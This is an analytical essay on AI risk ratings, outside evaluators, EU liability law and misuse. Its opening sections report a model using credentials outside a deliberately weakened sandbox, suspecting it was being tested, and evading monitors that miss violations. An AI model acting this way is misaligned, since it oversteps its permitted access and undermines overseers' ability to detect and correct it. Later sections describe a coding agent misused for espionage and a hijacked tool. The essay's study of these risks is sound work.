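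In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. Part of the evidence, reported by Help Net Security that month, came from a sandbox (a closed-off computer environment) that testers had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic also admitted that suspicions of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, which makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

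The rating can be low even with a rate of 3.1 percent because it concerns serious harm, which requires more than leaving a sandbox. Suppose the model oversteps its limits in 3.1 percent of situations where it has the chance, 1 in 1,000 of those acts could do serious damage, and monitors miss 19 percent of them. Multiplying the three gives about 6 serious harms per million such situations. The 1 in 1,000 is a guess. The 19 percent is the share of records in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra missed known safety violations when reviewing them for the institute, as Faisal reports. When Astra could also read the written reasoning, it missed violations in 51 percent of the records, which raises the estimate to about 16 per million.

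Multiplying the three figures also assumes that they are independent. A model that is good at recognising tests may also be good at recognising monitors, and its most dangerous acts would then be among those most likely to escape detection. Monitoring may also be getting harder. The institute's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) warned in May that the foundations of oversight would probably erode without intervention. By December, the institute's tests of new models showed that many of the properties monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

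"Low" has no number, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic means 6 in a million or 6 in a thousand, but they can compare it with earlier ratings. In April, Anthropic called the overall risk from Mythos Preview very low, though higher than for previous models. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company raised its estimate to "low" in August. Anthropic attributed the change to increased uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. This is reasonable, because a developer that discovers it knows less should be less confident. But it also means that "low" combines a judgement about the model with a judgement about the tests, and readers have to look at the evidence to see which changed.

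### Outside assessors

A developer that writes its own safety case also judges whether the case is good enough, and it has a financial interest in approving it. OpenAI says it uses outside testers partly to protect against "self-confirmation." Until recently, outsiders often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can already do damage inside the company during development. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place the model runs, and outsiders can't assess these by testing only the model.

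Both Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore begun to let assessors work on their premises.

| Arrangement | Access | What the assessor can publish | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access, including internal tools | Its own risk assessments, and whether redactions affected the findings | Certain non-public information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Its own report, and which requests for access OpenAI refused | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
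| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Its own reports, and the conditions and limits of its work | Confidential information |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company kept the authority to require redactions. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic used this authority to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster.

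METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they still cannot check the reasoning. The arrangement in effect replaces trust in Anthropic with trust in METR, which is an improvement as long as METR stays independent.

Access to the private version of Anthropic's report did reveal something the public could not have found out. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a best estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Nothing in the public report was false, but its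 emphasis differed from that of the private version.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further requests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but still holds OpenAI to the original promise, which seems right for a voluntary first step.

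The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious of Transluce's restrictions, since a model can do harm before its release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has power over the company, will receive the complete findings, but the agreement does not promise them to a regulator. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute, which could read such evidence on the public's behalf, has no legal power to demand access.

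### Evidence that would justify more confidence

In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) call for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. Until those exist, developers could make better use of the tools they have.

Before release, a developer could publish a prediction of how many serious failures will occur in the first million uses, and an outside assessor could later count them. If the count came close to the prediction for several models in a row, people would have good reason to trust that developer's tests. If failures kept exceeding the prediction, the developer would know that its tests did not resemble real use. But the assessor can only count the failures it detects, so this check also becomes less reliable as monitoring weakens.

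A developer could also measure, with users' consent, how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use, and compare that rate with the rate during actual tests. A small difference would rule out much of the worst case above, as would evidence that the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test.

Interpretability tools need their own test. One team could train a hidden fault into each of 20 models, and a second team, without knowing the faults, could use the tools to try to find them. If the second team found 18, the true success rate for faults of that kind would probably lie between about 68 and 99 percent. Planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident in training, so the result may overstate how well the tools find accidental faults. Developers could still use the measured rate in a safety case.

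The welfare office has an easier task than the model's developer because it needs evidence about only one use. It could take 3,000 genuine claims from last year, hide the outcomes and have the agent decide them again. Real records contain fewer of the inconsistencies that reveal a test. If experts found no serious error, the 3/*n* rule would put the rate of serious errors on such claims below 1 in 1,000. The office would have to start counting again whenever the developer changed the model or parliament changed the rules on benefits.

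## Who is responsible for misuse and unintended uses?

If the welfare office's agent handles 3,000 old claims without problems in a test, that is good evidence that it can handle new ones, but poor evidence about anything else people might do with it. A manager might use the agent to rank candidates for a vacancy, or a criminal might use the same underlying model to write fake letters to claimants. The agent might also change claimants' bank details even though its instructions forbid this.

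### Bad intentions, honest mistakes and disobedient systems

The criminal deliberately misuses the model. The manager wants a fair ranking but uses the agent outside its intended purpose. When the agent changes bank details against its instructions, the user has done nothing wrong.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts risks in a similar way, because different risks need different safeguards. It defines misuse as a user instructing a system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, and misalignment as the system knowingly causing harm the developer did not intend. A mistake is harm the system does not know it is causing, such as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line it does not know needs maintenance. A bad ranking of the manager's candidates would usually be a mistake in this sense.

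A warning that nobody has tested the agent on job applications may be enough to stop an honest manager. A criminal will ignore it, so the developer has to train the model to refuse, restrict who can use it, or detect the activity and close the account. None of these measures prevents an agent from changing bank details on its own. Preventing that requires limits enforced outside the agent.

Human oversight under Article 14 works only if the deployer wants to avoid harm. Suppose a gang uses a model to write 10,000 fake letters from the benefits office, and one member reads each letter before it goes out. This reviewer understands the model, has plenty of time and can reject anything. The reviewer removes 300 letters with implausible sums, which makes the fraud more effective. An overseer who works for the wrongdoer does not protect the victims, so somebody else, such as the developer, a bank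 or the police, has to be able to intervene.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed worked for the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while the attackers acted as the humans in the loop and made a handful of important decisions in each attack. Claude's training to refuse harmful requests did not prevent the campaign. Anthropic could close the accounts and warn the victims because the model was running on its own service.

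Monitoring of this kind harms honest users. Suppose 1 in 100,000 conversations is part of a serious crime, and an automated monitor flags 90 percent of those and 0.1 percent of the innocent ones. Out of 10 million conversations, it would flag 90 criminal ones and about 10,000 innocent ones. A developer that closed every flagged account would mostly punish honest customers. If its staff checked the flagged conversations first, they would still read the 10,000 or so innocent ones.

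### What "intended purpose" means

Article 3 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, defines the intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". This includes the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, so claims in advertisements count as well as those in the manual. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

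Misuse under the EU AI Act does not require bad intent. If a provider designed its hiring software for interviews in English, an employer who uses it on interviews in Spanish is misusing it. Article 14(2) requires the provider to account for such uses when it designs human oversight.

These definitions suit a product with one use, but they are hard to apply to a chatbot that a company sells for almost anything. If the chatbot's intended purpose covers every use, there is no misuse to foresee. If it covers only what the provider writes down, the provider can reduce its duties by listing fewer uses.

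In its draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of a broadly marketed system's intended purpose unless the provider consistently excludes them. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) observes that this standard may be hard to meet, since many providers advertise general-purpose tools for recruitment and other areas listed as high-risk.

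DLA Piper also writes that the user of a multi-purpose system defines its intended purpose, which is hard to reconcile with Article 3's reference to the provider. *Regulating AI Agents* welcomes the draft guidelines but says it is unsettled whether authorities may look beyond a provider's stated intention to how people actually use an agent. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, likewise finds the purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems harder to discern.

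The Commission's approach is fair to customers, but a provider can respond by excluding high-risk uses in all its materials while expecting many customers to use the system for them anyway. Those customers may then become responsible for those uses.

### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system.

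Suppose a firm with 30 employees subscribes to a general chatbot. Its personnel manager pastes in 200 job applications and asks for the best ten. Filtering job applications is a high-risk use, even if the manager makes the final choice. Once the high-risk rules apply, who counts as the provider will depend on what the chatbot company has told its customers.

| What the chatbot company's materials say | Who is the provider for the hiring use | What the chatbot company owes the employer |
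|---|---|---|
| Suitable for any office task, with no exclusions | The chatbot company | A system that meets the high-risk requirements |
| Only for drafting and summarising text, with no mention of changing it into a high-risk system | The employer | Technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing |
| Not for hiring or any other high-risk use, stated clearly everywhere | The employer | No cooperation under Article 25(2) |

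The table follows the draft guidelines and Article 25 as amended in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the original provider must normally help the new one to comply. The last row reflects an exemption from this duty for a provider that has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. An employer that makes such a change anyway has all the provider's duties but no right under this provision to the information it needs to fulfil them.

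The employer could do some tests itself, such as running the 200 applications twice, changing only the applicants' names, and checking whether the top ten stayed the same. But it cannot document how another company trained the model, so in practice it would have to buy a product made for hiring or go back to reading the applications.

That is a reasonable outcome if the employer knows the rule, but many small firms will not know it. A regulator can hardly see a manager pasting applications into a chatbot, but the chatbot's developer could program it to recognise the request and display a warning. This may be the cheapest safeguard for honest users.

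It is also uncertain whether one typed request is enough to "modify" a system's intended purpose. Article 3 defines that purpose by what the provider says, so on a literal reading a customer's request does not change it. However, this part of Article 25 would then rarely apply. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the article.

Screening tenants is harder to classify. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention private renting, but it includes assessing creditworthiness. DLA Piper reports that the draft guidelines define this as assessing someone's ability and willingness to pay for services or meet credit obligations, which could cover rent. A letting agency that asked the chatbot which applicant was most likely to pay on time might therefore become a provider, while one that asked who would be the quietest neighbour might not, even though the second question leaves more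 room for prejudice. Discrimination law could apply to both. Someone letting out a spare room may not be a deployer, since the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

### Sexualised images and a hijacked tool

Around the start of 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images. Many spread on X, the social network xAI also owned. A rule requiring users to supervise the chatbot would not have helped, because the users were asking for these images. But xAI controlled both the model and the service, and it restricted the feature after a public outcry.

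In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act to ban AI-generated child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, with different tests for providers and deployers. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Parliament.

A provider may not supply a system intended for making such material. The provider also may not supply a system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes it, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must match the state of the art and either prevent such output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material intentionally, so accidental output is not a violation.

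The part of the ban that applies to providers is more important, because many people who make these images do so privately, outside any professional activity, and so are probably not deployers. Criminal law has to deal with them. The ban therefore holds a company responsible for foreseeable, deliberate misuse by its customers, but does not require it to prevent every case. If a filter blocks 99.9 percent of a million attempts, 1,000 still succeed, and a regulator would have to decide whether that reduction is sufficient.

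*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, accepts that the ban is meant to address real harms but calls it rushed. It also objects that companies can still export AI systems that are illegal to use inside the EU.

The deployer of the AI was the victim in the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion in late October 2026, and the FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported. Binance's investigation, described by Futurism, found that the thieves had hijacked an AI tool during months of preparation. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was one of Binance's own and was the only new element in the attack.

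Binance wanted to prevent the theft, so an overseer on its staff could in principle have helped, unlike one who worked for the hackers. The company could also limit what the tool could reach and who could give it orders. The thieves are responsible for the crime, but Binance's share of responsibility depends on how much access it gave the tool and whether it ignored signs of tampering. If another company supplied the model, that company's share depends on whether the model had a weakness the company should have fixed or disclosed.

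### When a developer publishes the weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. A developer that keeps them on its own computers can refuse a request, close an account, correct a fault or switch the model off. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer has none of these powers over that copy. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone use it. People can also retrain a copy so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, which takes far less computing power than training the original.

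The EU's image ban takes this loss of control into account. Its recitals suggest that a provider which keeps control through a platform or web interface could track misuse and offer a way to report it. Under the recitals, corrective measures also depend partly on how the provider released the system, including whether it was open source. The safeguards only have to withstand circumvention that requires no "significant technical modification". It makes sense not to demand the impossible, but a company could reduce its later duties by giving up control. To prevent that, regulators would have to be strict about the safeguards in place before release.

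Whoever removes the safeguards from a published model does not automatically take on the developer's duties either. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not say who must comply when someone else modifies a general-purpose model. The Commission's working threshold for taking on those duties is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that is 10²⁵ operations, far more than it takes to train a model to stop refusing requests. Anyone who then uses the model to commit a crime is still criminally liable, but may be hard to find.

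Publishing a model's weights also has benefits. A hospital can use the model without sending patient records to another company, outside researchers can study it, and customers do not depend on one supplier. These are good reasons to publish many models, but developers have to put their safeguards in place before publishing.

The Chinese developer Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, while its predecessor had scored 33 percent. The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, but the model still kept 48 of the 57.5 percentage points it would otherwise have gained over its predecessor.

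One likely reason is that hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that removing a dangerous capability entirely had "so far remained elusive technically" and might damage useful abilities too much. Others can also train the missing material back in. Moonshot's attempt was still worthwhile because it may slow less skilled attackers, but it does not make the model safe to give to just anyone.

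Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 12 days after the release. During those 12 days, it could watch how people used the model on its own service and still decide not to publish the weights. A longer interval would have given it more time to discover problems while it could still act on them.

### Who pays for the harm

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, and DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* notes that its recitals treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Older products stay under the previous rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, according to Product Law Perspective (2026).

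The directive imposes strict liability, so an injured person must show only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A court assesses defectiveness partly by the product's reasonably foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The manufacturer can try to rebut that presumption.

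Suppose an AI agent controls the heating in a rented house. A hacker exploits a weakness in the agent and causes a fire that injures the tenant and destroys €20,000 of furniture. If the weakness was a defect, the manufacturer owes the tenant full compensation, even though the hacker was also to blame. If the defect was in a model another company supplied as a component, the tenant can claim the whole amount from either company. Neither company can use a contract the tenant signed to avoid liability.

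The directive would do little for most of the victims described earlier. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally. A job applicant whom the chatbot wrongly ranked eleventh has suffered none of these. Binance and the organisations the hackers spied on could not claim either, because the directive compensates only natural persons. A woman whose photograph someone altered with Grok might have a claim if she could show psychological harm and persuade a court that weak safeguards were a defect.

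Manufacturers also have a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. An AI developer might use it to argue that nobody could have predicted what its model did. The test is objective, so a developer cannot rely on its own failure to look for the defect. A court might also reason that everyone in the field knew such models behave unexpectedly, even if nobody knew of this particular fault. Developers' uncertainty about their models would then count against them.

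The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped more of these victims. The Commission proposed it in 2022 to make it easier to sue over AI under national fault-based law, including for discrimination in recruitment. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

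Developers can use contracts to pass liability to deployers, a practice that the Joint Committee on Human Rights criticises in Britain. Suppose an employer pays £2,000 a year for hiring software, and the terms limit the supplier's liability to one year's fees. If rejected applicants win £500,000 for discrimination, the employer bears £498,000, even if the fault lay in the model. The EU's directive stops companies from using contracts to limit what they owe an injured person, but it does not generally stop them from agreeing among themselves who ultimately bears the cost. A developer with enough bargaining power could therefore still pass much of the cost to its customers.

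### The developers' reply

Meta and Microsoft favour more uniform standards, according to Computer Weekly, but these could still leave deployers with the cost. In a UK Parliament transcript, one witness said that existing law on liability and responsibility applies to AI as it does to other statistical methods. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks AI is outside the law, but the human rights committee objects that existing law holds the wrong company responsible.

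A stronger defence is that the developer does not choose how the model is used. A company that supplies a model to thousands of businesses cannot know that one of them is screening tenants with it, or what the local housing law allows. *Regulating AI Agents* supports part of this defence by pointing out that model developers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone combines a model with particular tools in a particular setting. Developers could also argue that if they had to pay for every misuse, they would offer fewer features and publish fewer weights, which would hurt honest users.

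This defence is convincing for the tenant-screening example but much less so for Grok, where the company ran the service and the misuse was easy to foresee. *Regulating AI Agents* also argues that some safeguards, such as those against prohibited content, are more reliable when built into the model than into thousands of separate products. It cites the American experience of software companies shifting risk management onto users who lacked the practical control to do it.

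### What would settle the allocation

Some of the dispute is about what the law means. The Commission could clarify in its guidelines on Article 25 whether a customer becomes a provider by typing a request, and the Court of Justice could eventually give a binding answer. Legislators would still have to decide whether the result was fair.

To assign responsibility for misuse, lawmakers need to know who can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose one kind of misuse causes €10 million of harm a year. A filter in the model would cost the developer €1 million and prevent 60 percent of the harm. Checks by 5,000 deployers would cost €1,000 each, or €5 million in total, and prevent 70 percent. After costs, the filter would save €5 million and the checks €2 million. If the two work independently, adding the checks to the filter would cost €5 million and prevent only another €2.8 million of harm, so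 the law should place the duty on the developer. For tenant screening, the letting agency might be able to prevent misuse more cheaply, because it knows what it is asking the model and why.

Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for most uses, but companies could start collecting them. After a serious incident, the developer and the deployer could each give an independent investigator a record of what they knew, when they knew it and what they could have stopped. A few dozen such investigations would show whether the company that pays is usually the one that could have prevented the harm.

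Before a developer publishes a model's weights, an outside team could try to undo the safeguards on a private copy and report how much time and money it took. If the team restored Kimi's hacking score to 90 percent in an afternoon, Moonshot could not reasonably claim that removing training data was a safeguard against skilled attackers. Moonshot would have a much better case for holding whoever undid the safeguards responsible for later misuse if the work took months and a large budget.
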